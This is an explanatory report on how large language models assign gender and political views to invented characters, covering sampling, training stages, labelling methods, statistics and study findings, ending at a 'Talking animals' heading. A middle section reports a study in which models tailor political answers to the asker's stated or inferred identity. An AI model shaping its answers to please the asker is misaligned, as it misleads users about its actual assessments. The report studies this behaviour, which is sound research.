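# Political and gender associations in the characters generated by large language models

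## What a generated character is and how a model comes to write one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large collection of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They constantly invent people, such as the heroine of a bedtime story, the sample customer in a marketing plan, or the imaginary voter who answers a survey. In this report, a character is any invented person or person-like figure that a model describes or speaks as. Characters usually have a gender and occasionally a political outlook, and in many cases the user asked for neither. Researchers measure how often each kind of character appears and whether gender and political outlook are related, for instance whether the women in a model's stories hold progressive views more often than the men do.

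A user might give a model a short text, called a prompt, such as "Write about a nurse who moves to a new town." This prompt specifies an occupation and an event but not the nurse's name, sex, age or opinions. A story of any length will probably need a name and a pronoun by its second sentence, so the model has to supply them.

### One token after another

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how a model generates text. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation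 on the longer text.

Suppose the next word in a story is a first name, and only four names have a real chance: Sarah, Maria, Elena and James, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (The scores come from Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, where they belong to the possible actions of a customer-support program. They don't describe how any real model scores these names.) The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder draws one of the four, say Sarah. "Sarah" is then part of the text the model conditions on, so when a pronoun is due, "she" will score far above "he".

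Everything later in the story depends on that draw in the same way. If Sarah joins a church choir or a tenants' union in the fourth paragraph, the probability of that detail depended on her already being a nurse, new in town, and a woman named Sarah. The model doesn't assign political views in a separate step. An association between gender and politics can arise because political details have different probabilities after "she" than after "he".

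*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a model starts with a distribution of possible characters, which each new piece of text narrows. On this view, a model asked to write about a nurse has no particular nurse in mind at the start. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one.

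They add in a footnote that a hidden monologue could record the choice in advance. This has since become ordinary. Reasoning models, common since late 2024, write working text before the visible answer, and may write "Sarah, 34, recently divorced" there before the story opens. The model still samples the character, but does so earlier, in text the user may never see.

### Temperature, and why one story is not enough

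Users and researchers can adjust how the decoder draws. The main setting is temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. For the same four scores as before, Hydari and Iqbal work out the probabilities at three temperatures:

| Name | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Maria | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
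| Elena | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| James | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the share of stories with a male nurse, James, from about 0.1% to about 8%. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder picks the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding), and James never appears. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen threshold. At temperature 1 and a threshold of 0.95, Sarah, Maria and Elena are enough to reach the threshold, so James is excluded.

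*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how the decoder explores the distribution, not what the model knows. Temperature still affects any count of characters, because the count is taken from the model's outputs. If a model gives "she" a probability of 60 percent and "he" 40 percent at temperature 1, it will write "she" about 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.2, and always under greedy decoding. The same scores can therefore produce a mild lean or a total one, so a count of female nurses means little unless the decoding setting is known.

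The randomness also means that a single story is almost no evidence of what a model tends to write. With the toy numbers at temperature 1, a batch of twenty stories would contain no James about two times in three, and a reader could easily conclude that the model never writes male nurses. With two hundred stories, the chance of getting no James falls to about 2 percent. If an attribute is evenly split between women and men, a hundred stories will typically contain anything from 40 to 60 women, and it takes a thousand to narrow the range to between 47 and 53 percent. Stories from one prompt, however many there are, don't show what happens with a different prompt, so careful studies vary the wording as well.

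### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers keep the details of training secret for most commercial models. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented exception. The institute released the training data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the training sequence in *Olmo 3*.

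Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, and its parameters are adjusted so that it predicts each next token better. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one that trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals.

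This makes the nurse prompt awkward for a base model, which might continue it with a list of other writing exercises. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) avoided the problem by giving Olmo's base model a first-person description that ends with the opening of a narrative, and giving the later versions a plain instruction to write one. This is sensible, but it means the base model and the assistant built on it are never given exactly the same prompt.

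Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3 it begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue the next-token training on example prompts paired with good responses. There were about 2.1 million of these pairs in the version that Gadhia and colleagues studied. Usually only the response counts towards the training error. Some of the responses are stories, so the model learns to predict the names and pronouns in them. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), an investigation of why model-written stories resemble one another, found 59,266 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data that came from WildChat and datasets derived from it. WildChat is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

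Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It compares the model with a frozen earlier copy and rewards it for raising the probability of the better response more than that of the worse one, both relative to the copy. Because the mark applies to the whole response, training also favours incidental features that are more common in the better responses. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, the better responses came from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and the worse ones from a very small model in the same family. If the large model happened to write more female nurses than the small one, DPO would push Olmo towards female nurses, although nobody had expressed a preference about the nurses' gender.

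In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. An answer of 77 gets a reward of 1, any other answer gets 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. A story about a nurse has no correct answer, so pure RLVR can affect how the model writes her only as a side effect, through parameters used for both arithmetic and storytelling. However, Olmo's developers extended this stage to general chat, which is closer to storytelling.

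Pretraining and post-training are also less distinct than their names imply. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the second part of base training, so even Olmo's base model has been trained on some assistant-style text. This matters for the dispute over whether links between gender and politics come from pretraining or post-training. Olmo's three-stage recipe is only one of several. According to Lambert, leading commercial models go through many rounds of post-training, and some developers in 2026 train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. The finished product may also place a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see, before the user's request, "Write about a nurse".

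### Stated, elicited and volunteered attributes

How much a character's gender or politics reveals about a model depends on what the prompt already specified. The field has no agreed terms for this, so this report uses three working labels. A stated attribute is one the prompt specifies, as in "a woman who is a surgeon". An elicited attribute is one the prompt requires but leaves the model to choose, as in "include a political orientation". A volunteered attribute is one the model adds when the prompt neither specifies nor requires it. Gadhia and colleagues draw part of this distinction with their "gender-given" and "gender-assumed" settings.

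Lambert's textbook contains a small example of a model volunteering a character's sex, printed there for another purpose. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek received the same request for a short poem about a goldfish, with no hint of the fish's sex. One made the fish male, writing that its "little world" may be "his pride". The other addressed the fish as "you" throughout and left its sex open.

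All three kinds can occur in a single project. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write profiles of imaginary Americans. Sex, age, race and state came from census data, so they were stated. One version used a form with fields for ideology and party, which the model filled in, so politics was elicited. Another version dropped the form and asked for a vivid description of the person without mentioning politics, so any politics in it was volunteered. This last case is slightly ambiguous, because the instructions did call for diversity in "perspectives".

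Other prompts strain the labels more.

If a user asks for a nurse with a full name and the model gives her a woman's name, her gender is volunteered rather than elicited under the definition, since the model could have answered with Jordan or Alex. But most English first names carry a gender, so the request makes it much harder to leave gender unspecified, and it would be a mistake to pool such prompts with ones where the model was free to leave the nurse nameless. A prompt that supplies the name Sarah comes so close to stating a gender that it belongs with the prompts that do state one. Prompts often supply a name and state a gender together. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) reproduces a request for a reference letter for "Kelly, a 22 year old female student at UCLA".

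A form with a field for political orientation elicits one explicitly, and the options it offers can affect the answers. Li and colleagues offered five ideologies, from "Very Liberal" to "Very Conservative", and four party labels: Democrat, Republican, Independent and Other. The model has to choose from these even for a character with no interest in politics. An open field that accepted "not interested" could produce a different distribution from the same model. A completed form also doesn't show how often the model would have mentioned politics unprompted.

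A model may write a nurse who never mentions a party but drives an electric car and marches for the climate, though the prompt requested neither detail. Readers have to infer her politics, and the march is much better evidence than the car, because marching is a public stand on a political issue, while the car may just have been cheap to run. The cautious course is to record a position on climate and no party. Counting her as a Democrat would import a correlation from real American life into the data, when a study of generated characters should be testing such correlations. Li and colleagues asked simulated people which car they would choose separately from how they would vote.

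### Why gender turns up more often than politics

A writer in English can hardly avoid giving a character a gender, but can easily leave out the character's politics. The ordinary singular pronouns for a person are "he" and "she", and a page about one nurse will need them a dozen times. First names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and words like "mother" and "husband" also tend to indicate gender. No English pronoun indicates which party a person votes for. A novelist can follow a nurse through four hundred pages without revealing how she votes, and most readers would not notice.

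A writer can avoid gendered pronouns by using singular "they", addressing the character as "you", or writing in the first person as the character. Models sometimes do the last of these, so Gadhia and colleagues could not simply count pronouns; 15.9 percent of the narratives they had requested about a man or a woman were in the first person and contained no gendered pronoun. Other languages mark gender differently. Finnish has one pronoun for both sexes. In Spanish, the user must normally choose between *enfermero* and *enfermera* when typing the prompt, and so specifies the nurse's gender before the model writes anything.

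Nearly every English story provides evidence about gender, but most leave out politics unless the model is prompted to include it. That is why so much of the evidence on politics concerns elicited views. Stories that include politics unprompted are not a representative sample, since they will tend to be about elections, strikes or protests.

### What people use generated characters for

Fiction is the most familiar use, and the one in which models most often add attributes that the user didn't request, because a request for a story rarely specifies much about the people in it. When a parent asks for a children's story about a brave rabbit, the model chooses a pronoun for the rabbit, and the child listening can't ask for another draft. Lin and Li also list reference letters, résumés and news items among the texts in which models describe people, though the people in those texts are often real.

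Designers and marketers use models to write user personas, which are imaginary customers with names, jobs, habits and frustrations that help a team test an idea. Personas usually come from a template, so their attributes are mostly elicited. Li and colleagues also mention simulated patients for training therapists and simulated visitors for testing websites.

The most demanding use of generated characters is as synthetic respondents, which answer survey questions in place of real people. A thousand synthetic respondents standing in for Ohio voters have to resemble those voters, whereas a character in a novel can be anyone. Researchers typically specify some demographic facts, let the model fill in the rest, and then give the character the survey, so a detail the model invented can change the answers.

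## How gender and politics are read from generated characters

To show that a model mostly writes nurses as progressive women, researchers have to write a prompt, decide how many stories to collect, label each nurse's gender and politics, compute a statistic from the labels, and compare it with a baseline. Each step can change the result, and early errors carry through to the end.

### Writing the prompt

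The simplest design is story completion. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to complete the line "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" in up to three sentences. They also swapped in six other animals for the bear and three other places for the river. In such a short story, a model can easily leave gender out by using only "the bear" and "it".

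Occupation prompts give the model less freedom. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked for a story opening with the full name of a main character, who was assigned one of 106 occupations. Asking for a full name makes almost every character's gender easy to classify, but leaves the model little room to avoid gender.

A form, or any other prompt that demands particular attributes, can make models state details they usually leave out. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared open and demanding prompts on six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The open version asked for a story of at most 120 words about a character such as a teacher in Brazil. In the typical batch of 30 outputs, all 30 gave the character's gender and none gave a usable race, religion or sexual orientation. The demanding version required all four attributes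 in the story and again in four lines at the end, and the models mostly complied. Politics was not among the four, but models probably treat it more like religion than gender, leaving it out unless the prompt asks for it.

Elicitation therefore produces data where models volunteer attributes too rarely to count. But Zheng and colleagues warn against treating their elicited results as estimates of what the models do unprompted, and in a separate experiment the mix of characters differed between prompts that asked for no attributes, one, or all four. The order of fields on a form could also matter, since whatever the model fills in first affects the rest.

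Free description, which Li and colleagues used in one version of their personas, is the common design closest to how people ordinarily use language models. But many of the characters it produces show no sign of their politics.

The language of the prompt can affect the results as much as its form. In a preliminary test on one DeepSeek model, Zheng and colleagues found that 68.4 percent of characters were female with English prompts and 43.2 percent with matched Chinese ones. Rewording the English prompt made a much smaller difference.

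### Collecting the stories

Chen and colleagues opened 75 separate conversations for each combination of occupation and model. Separate conversations matter because a model that writes ten nurses in one conversation generates the tenth with the first nine in its context, which may lead it to vary the characters. Gadhia and colleagues collected 20 narratives at each of four temperatures for each prompt that left gender open. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) uses 10 ChatGPT narratives for each combination of nine professions and four countries.

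When an attribute is evenly split, a batch of 75 characters gives its share to within about 11 percentage points either way, a batch of 30 to within 18, and a batch of 10 to within 31. In the ChatGPT study, six of the ten civil engineers in Germany were women and none of the ten in India were. Chance would produce a gap that wide in roughly one comparison in a hundred. But nine professions and four countries allow 54 such comparisons, and civil engineers showed the strongest divergence, so the gap is little more than a reason to collect more stories.

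### Labelling gender

Pronouns are the obvious evidence of a character's gender, but in a story with a bear and a farmer, "she" could refer to either. Finkley and colleagues used a program called FastCoref for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. They hand-checked 200 stories, 50 from each of four labels: masculine, feminine, neutral pronoun, and no pronoun. All 50 masculine labels were correct, but only 40 of the 50 feminine labels were.

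This method fails on first-person stories, which was one reason Chen and colleagues used names instead. They extracted each main character's name, used a program to estimate how strongly it leans female or male, and dropped names that scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A hand check of 3,000 stories found 98.77 percent accuracy.

That figure is high partly because most names in the stories were easy to classify. The band for neutral names is very narrow, so a name that scores 0.52 counts as fully gendered, and an ambiguous name like Jordan will usually be classified as male or female. Some names also differ in gender between countries. Andrea is normally a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. When stories are set in many countries, a classifier built on one country's names will make errors that vary with the setting, and these could look like a cultural difference in the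 model.

A third option is to have another language model read the story. Gadhia and colleagues used a small model, Flan-T5 XL, to classify the subject as male, female or neither, based on names, titles and pronouns. They tested it on 9,600 narratives whose prompts had stated a gender. The label matched the prompt in 90.5 percent of cases, was "none" in 4.0 percent and was the other gender in 5.5 percent. Some of those mismatches may not be labelling errors, since the subject's gender in a story can differ from the one stated in the prompt.

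Zheng and colleagues gave their model labeller stricter rules. It had to quote the exact words that showed a character's gender, and it could not infer gender from a name or an occupation. Under these rules, it could not assign Maya a gender from the sentence "Maya led the engineering review", while a name classifier would count her as a woman. Neither approach is wrong, but the gender shares they produce are not directly comparable. One of the authors checked 432 outputs without seeing the labeller's answers. Averaged across all four attributes, 90.5 percent of the labels were correct, and the labeller found 94.5 percent of the attributes present.

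Looser rules let coders classify stories they would otherwise exclude, but risk circularity. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* coded gender from pronouns and family roles, but also from descriptions of work and behaviour that are culturally associated with one gender. If a coder decides that a gentle, self-effacing nurse must be a woman, that decision will later count as evidence that the model writes women as gentle and self-effacing.

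Readers often associate a description with a gender even when it contains no pronouns. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected ratings of 316 physical attributes, such as a defined jawline, from 304 people in the United States. For 53 percent of the attributes, raters associated the attribute significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. When 16 language models did the same task, their ratings fell in a narrower range than people's, and they declined to answer most often about non-binary people. If a model with this pattern were used to label characters, it would leave the most gaps in the data for non-binary characters, who are already the fewest.

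### Rare groups and labelling errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 characters, of whom 10 are women, and a labeller gets 5 percent of each gender wrong. On average, it will label 9.5 of the women correctly and mislabel 49.5 of the 990 men as women. The reported female share is then 5.9 percent instead of the true 1 percent, and about five in six of the characters labelled as women are men. If the characters were evenly split between women and men, the same labeller would report 50 percent women on average, because the errors cancel.

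If the error rate *e* is known and equal in both directions, the true share is (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). With an error rate of 5 percent, this corrects an observed share of 5.9 percent to 1 percent. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in *e*. If the labeller's real error rate were 4 percent and the researcher assumed 5, the formula would give a female share slightly below zero.

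Finkley and colleagues found 513 feminine talking animals in 23,800 stories, or 2.2 percent. In their hand check, one feminine label in five was wrong. If that rate holds for all 513, about 410 remain and the share falls to 1.7 percent. Female animals are clearly rare at either figure, but errors of this size might undermine a claim that one model writes twice as many of them as another. With a group this small, it is sensible to read every story in it.

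The denominator also needs to be stated. Those 513 characters are 2.2 percent of all the animals but 5.0 percent of those with a masculine or feminine pronoun, because most had neither. Gadhia and colleagues drop characters labelled "none" before computing odds, so their figures, like the 5.0 percent, cover only gendered characters.

### Labelling politics

The usual methods of labelling politics measure rather different things.

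The easiest way to read a character's politics is to take the label the model gives it, as when the model fills in "Liberal" or "Republican" on a form. This measures which political identity the model attaches to the rest of the profile. The label is weak evidence of what the character believes, since a person can call herself a moderate and want private health insurance abolished.

A questionnaire measures a character's beliefs more directly. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (Chi, Jamalova and colleagues, 2026) built 734 characters from the scripts of 160 American films. A model wrote 15 short observations about each character based on dialogue and scene descriptions. GPT-5-mini then answered three World Values Survey questions as that character, including whether men make better political leaders than women. The prompt did not state the character's gender, yet female characters rejected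 male privilege more strongly than male characters did on all three questions.

Chi and colleagues conclude that the gender difference emerged from behaviour in the scripts. That is possible, but the prompt included the character's name, which usually indicates gender, and some of the characters are famous. The researchers acknowledge that their results mix what is in the script with what the model already associates with such people. The same problem affects any questionnaire given to an invented character. If the profile doesn't mention immigration, the answer to a question about it has to come from somewhere else, which may be the model's default answer or a stereotype about people with that name, age and job.

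The questionnaire may also be biased. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 36 of them as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as neither. On a scale from −2 to 2, where mild agreement counts as one point, somebody who mildly agreed with every statement would average 0.26 to the right. A character written as agreeable would therefore look a little more conservative than she is.

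The main advantage of simulated votes is that they are easy to check against real elections. Li and colleagues used them alongside other questions. But a vote reduces all of a character's views to a choice between candidates, and it depends on who is running. A model can also predict a female character's vote correctly from how women of her age in her state tend to vote, without giving her any political views. This is a serious problem in a study of gender and politics, because the model may have based the vote on the same link that the study is testing.

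Finally, people or models can code the political content of free text. This is the only one of the four methods that captures unprompted political content, but it leaves many characters without a political code. Coders need a rule for what counts as a political position, for example that attending a climate march does but owning an electric car doesn't. Ideally, they should work on copies with names and pronouns masked. Otherwise they may read the same vague remark about "fighting for the community" as progressive from a woman and neutral from a man, and so create the association they are looking for.

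### Does it matter who seems to be asking?

Researchers have mostly given political questionnaires to models directly, with no character involved, and have usually found that the models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that part of this lean is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On their account, a bare list of political questions looks like it came from an academic, so the model tailors its answers to what an academic would like.

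In April 2026, researchers put 1,643 questions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test and two sets by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers then repeated 587 of them under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about themselves. One version opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another began the same sentence with "As a progressive Democrat". The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total.

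For the 500 repeated questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, the researchers checked which party's real answers the model's answer was closer to. They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match another.

| What the asker said | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
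| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Measured by distance, the average shift to the right for the Republican was about eight times the shift to the left for the Democrat. All six models showed the same imbalance. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, the models were also asked to say which answer the asker wanted to hear. They picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time when the asker's identity was not stated, 87 percent when the asker was progressive, and 19 percent when the asker was conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of responses.

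This is good evidence that a stated partisan identity changes the answers a great deal, so a single audit score does not predict how a model will answer a Republican. The evidence that an unstated academic identity causes the default lean is weaker.

One difficulty is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models obeying an instruction against their own leanings should have resisted. But the correlation doesn't separate the two explanations, because if all six models had followed the instruction and ended up in the same place, the ones that started furthest left would still have moved furthest. It also rests on only six models.

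The other difficulty comes from Törnberg and Schimmel's own extra tests, in which the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a survey that had come in the mail. If the default lean existed mainly to please an imagined academic, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. The shift was 0.032, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. Törnberg and Schimmel call the baseline lean real and say they have not shown that it would vanish under a neutral prompt.

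None of the responses in this study came from an invented character, so applying its findings to characters takes some guesswork. A model asked for a bedtime story may infer that the asker is a parent. A questionnaire put to a character looks much more like an academic audit, and what the model infers about the asker from that format can affect the answers alongside the character's profile. The effect is probably largest for thin profiles, which give the model little else to go on.

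*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison from fiction, though on gender instead of politics. It collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using prompts that varied the narrator's role and whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Stories for sons put more emphasis on agency and less on warmth towards others than stories for daughters. The narrator's gender mostly made little difference to that gap.

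If a model's inference about who is asking shifted every character to the left, it would produce more progressive characters but would not necessarily make women more progressive than men. That difference would require a stronger shift for one gender.

### Share and association

Take 100 characters, 50 women and 50 men, of whom 60 are progressive. The female share is 50 percent and the progressive share is 60 percent. These two numbers leave the relation between gender and politics completely open:

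| | Progressive women | Progressive men | Progressive share | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No association | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 1 |
| Strong association | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 21 |

The odds of an attribute are the number of characters who have it divided by the number who don't. In the second row, the odds of being progressive are 45/5, or 9, for women and 15/35, or about 0.43, for men. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of 21. A model can match the population on gender and on politics separately and still generate characters among whom nearly all the women are progressive and most of the men are not.

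When 90 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men are progressive, the women are three times as likely as the men to be progressive, but the odds ratio is 21. Odds ratios grow quickly when a group gets close to 0 or 100 percent, so it helps to print the two percentages next to them. With only 100 characters, the estimate is also very uncertain, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 63.

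Random labelling errors make an association look weaker. If the labeller in this example swaps the gender of 5 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men, regardless of their politics, the expected odds ratio drops from 21 to about 13.6. Errors that depend on politics can make the association look either weaker or stronger, which is why a labeller that guesses gender from a character's activities is risky here.

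An association between gender and politics can also come from the mix of prompts. Suppose 100 stories feature 50 nurses, 45 of them women, and 50 mechanics, 45 of them men, and that 80 percent of the nurses and 20 percent of the mechanics are progressive, regardless of gender. Pooled together, 37 of the 50 women and 13 of the 50 men are progressive, an odds ratio of about 8, although the ratio within each occupation is exactly 1. The pooled figure correctly describes what a reader of all 100 stories would find, but it would be misleading as evidence that gender and politics are linked other than through occupation.

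To separate the two, researchers compare characters within the same occupation or use logistic regression, which estimates how each attribute affects the odds while holding the others constant. Gadhia and colleagues used logistic regression for gender, with terms for occupation, education, temperature and training stage. With occupation held constant, a university degree in the profile roughly doubled the odds that the character was a woman (odds ratio 2.03).

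No method can estimate the association between gender and politics within a group of characters who are all the same gender. Some of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested made all 30 of their American chief executives women, which left no male executives to compare them with.

### Choosing a baseline

To say that a model writes too many or too few of some group, one needs a baseline. Women are 33.0 percent of chief executives in the United States according to labour statistics, and 49.8 percent of the country's residents. A model that made 40 percent of its American chief executives women would be over the first baseline and under the second. (The six models in the study by Zheng and colleagues ranged from 77 to 100 percent, which is over both.)

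People's beliefs about an occupation are another possible baseline. Chen and colleagues took ratings from a 2003 study of how male or female people judged each job to be on a scale from 1 to 7, and converted them to percentages, so that a rating of 4 became 50 percent male. The median occupation was 56.5 percent male by these ratings and 47.3 percent male in the labour statistics. The conversion is rough, since the raters were not estimating percentages, and the ratings are two decades older than the labour data. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared how the models and the baselines rank the occupations from most female to most male. A model's ranking can match people's beliefs closely even when the model writes far more women in every job than people would expect.

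Human-written fiction is the natural comparison for the models' stories, but it is the hardest to get under equal conditions. Finkley and colleagues had an unusually close match, because 1,327 people had completed almost the same sentence about an animal for *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. These people made 13.4 percent of their animals feminine, about six times the models' 2.2 percent. However, all of their animals went to the river, and the figure for the models' river stories is 2.8 percent, so the like-for-like ratio is just under five. The volunteers were also mostly readers of the site, who may not write like children's authors.

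Surveys supply the baselines for political views, and their data can be out of date. The Pew answers that Törnberg and Schimmel compared with models in 2026 date from 2017 to 2021. The choice of survey questions can also determine whether characters appear more traditional or more egalitarian than the public. Compared with American respondents to the World Values Survey, the film characters of Chi and colleagues were more inclined to say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, by 1.57 points on a five-point scale. But they were less inclined to say that men make better political leaders (by 0.77) or that university matters more for boys (by 1.21).

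The gap between male and female characters was wider than the gap between real men and women, which is an exaggeration whatever the averages are. Judging whether the characters exaggerate the link between gender and politics likewise requires a baseline from a survey that compares women and men, which labour statistics and census totals cannot provide.

All of these baselines are descriptive, and which distribution a model should produce is a separate question. Gadhia and colleagues state that they use labour statistics as a reference point, not a target.

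### Measuring processing instead of output

The methods described so far measure what a model writes. Psychologists have long worried that people's answers may hide associations they would rather not express, and since 1998 many have used the Implicit Association Test to detect them. Lin and Li describe this test as the inspiration for much of the work on implicit bias in models. It measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. If someone is slower when "woman" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family", researchers infer that the person associates women with family.

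The usual adaptation for language models leaves out the timing. The model gets a list of words and assigns each to one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, so the test still measures output. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the score as the sum of the proportions of stereotypical pairings in the two word categories, minus 1. If 80 percent of the home words go to Julia and 70 percent of the office words go to Ben, the score is 0.5. Random pairing gives 0 on average.

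Calvin Lai, a social psychologist, and Messi Lee restored an equivalent of reaction time in a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave reasoning models sorting tasks that either fitted a common association or reversed it, and counted the reasoning tokens each model produced before answering. Extra tokens on the reversed task correspond to a slower key press by a person. The comparison is loose, because a model may also write more when it discusses whether the task is sexist. The method can still detect a difference between two tasks that a model answers equally well, which counting finished characters cannot do.

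## The gender models give characters when the prompt leaves it open

Language models mostly write women when a prompt asks for a worker, but almost no females when it asks for a talking animal. Both findings rest on thousands of stories whose prompts left gender open. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the difference can't come simply from testing different models.

### Workers

Chen and colleagues generated stories about people in 106 occupations using ten models from 2024 or early 2025. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Google's Gemini, three sizes of Google's smaller Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

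Depending on the model, women typically made up between 65 and a little over 80 percent of the main characters. Across the ten models, 35 occupations were at least 80 percent female and only 5 were at least 80 percent male. Individual models were more lopsided. Each one made at least half of the occupations more than 80 percent female. These occupations included some that people regard as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

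Averaged over occupations, the share of male characters was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than the share of men in American labour statistics, and 19 points lower for GPT-4o. These models are old as of December 2026, but the newer models Zheng and colleagues tested show a similar skew for American chief executives.

The model still has the usual associations between jobs and genders, despite generating so many female lawyers. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking of the occupations with people's ratings and with the labour statistics. Tau measures how often two rankings put a pair of occupations in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

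Tau with people's ratings ranged from 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.74 for the smallest Gemma, so the models and the raters ordered 73 to 87 percent of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Tau with the labour statistics was lower for all ten models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the actual workforce. This holds for all ten models, but the difference is sometimes small. For GPT-4o the values are 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.54 for the workforce, a difference of about 80 pairs out of 5,565. Some of the difference may also come from the labour data, which combine jobs that the raters judged separately. "Writer" and "author" share one government category, for instance, and coarser data tend to match any ranking less well. A safer conclusion is that the models' order follows both stereotypes and the workforce. The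 two are hard to separate anyway, since people's ideas about who does a job come partly from who does it.

### How women can be the majority while the stereotypes stay

Both findings can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model starts with a realistic share of women in each of four occupations, and something in its training then multiplies the odds of a female character by ten in each.

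| Occupation | Women before | Women after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 90% | 99% |
| Teacher | 70% | 96% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 87% |
| Mechanic | 5% | 34% |

The average share of women rises from 51 to 79 percent, and lawyers go from mostly male to overwhelmingly female. But the order of the four jobs stays the same, so Kendall's tau between the two columns is 1. The odds ratio between nurses and mechanics is also the same in both columns, at 171.

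This kind of shift is easy to produce in a language model. If the model is choosing between one female and one male name, adding 2.3 to the female name's score before the softmax multiplies the odds of that name by about ten, whatever the occupation. A general push towards women would therefore not change which jobs the model associates more strongly with men. Chen and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, although they didn't test whether the shift is the same size in every job.

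The second column is less stereotyped than the first by some measures but not others. The gap between nurses and mechanics shrinks from 85 to 64 percentage points, while the gap between lawyers and mechanics grows from 35 to 53. In the second column, two in three mechanics are still men, but hardly any lawyers are, and that near-absence of male lawyers matches neither the workforce nor the stereotype.

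Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the shift, partly because the much older GPT-2 XL wrote mostly men.

### Talking animals

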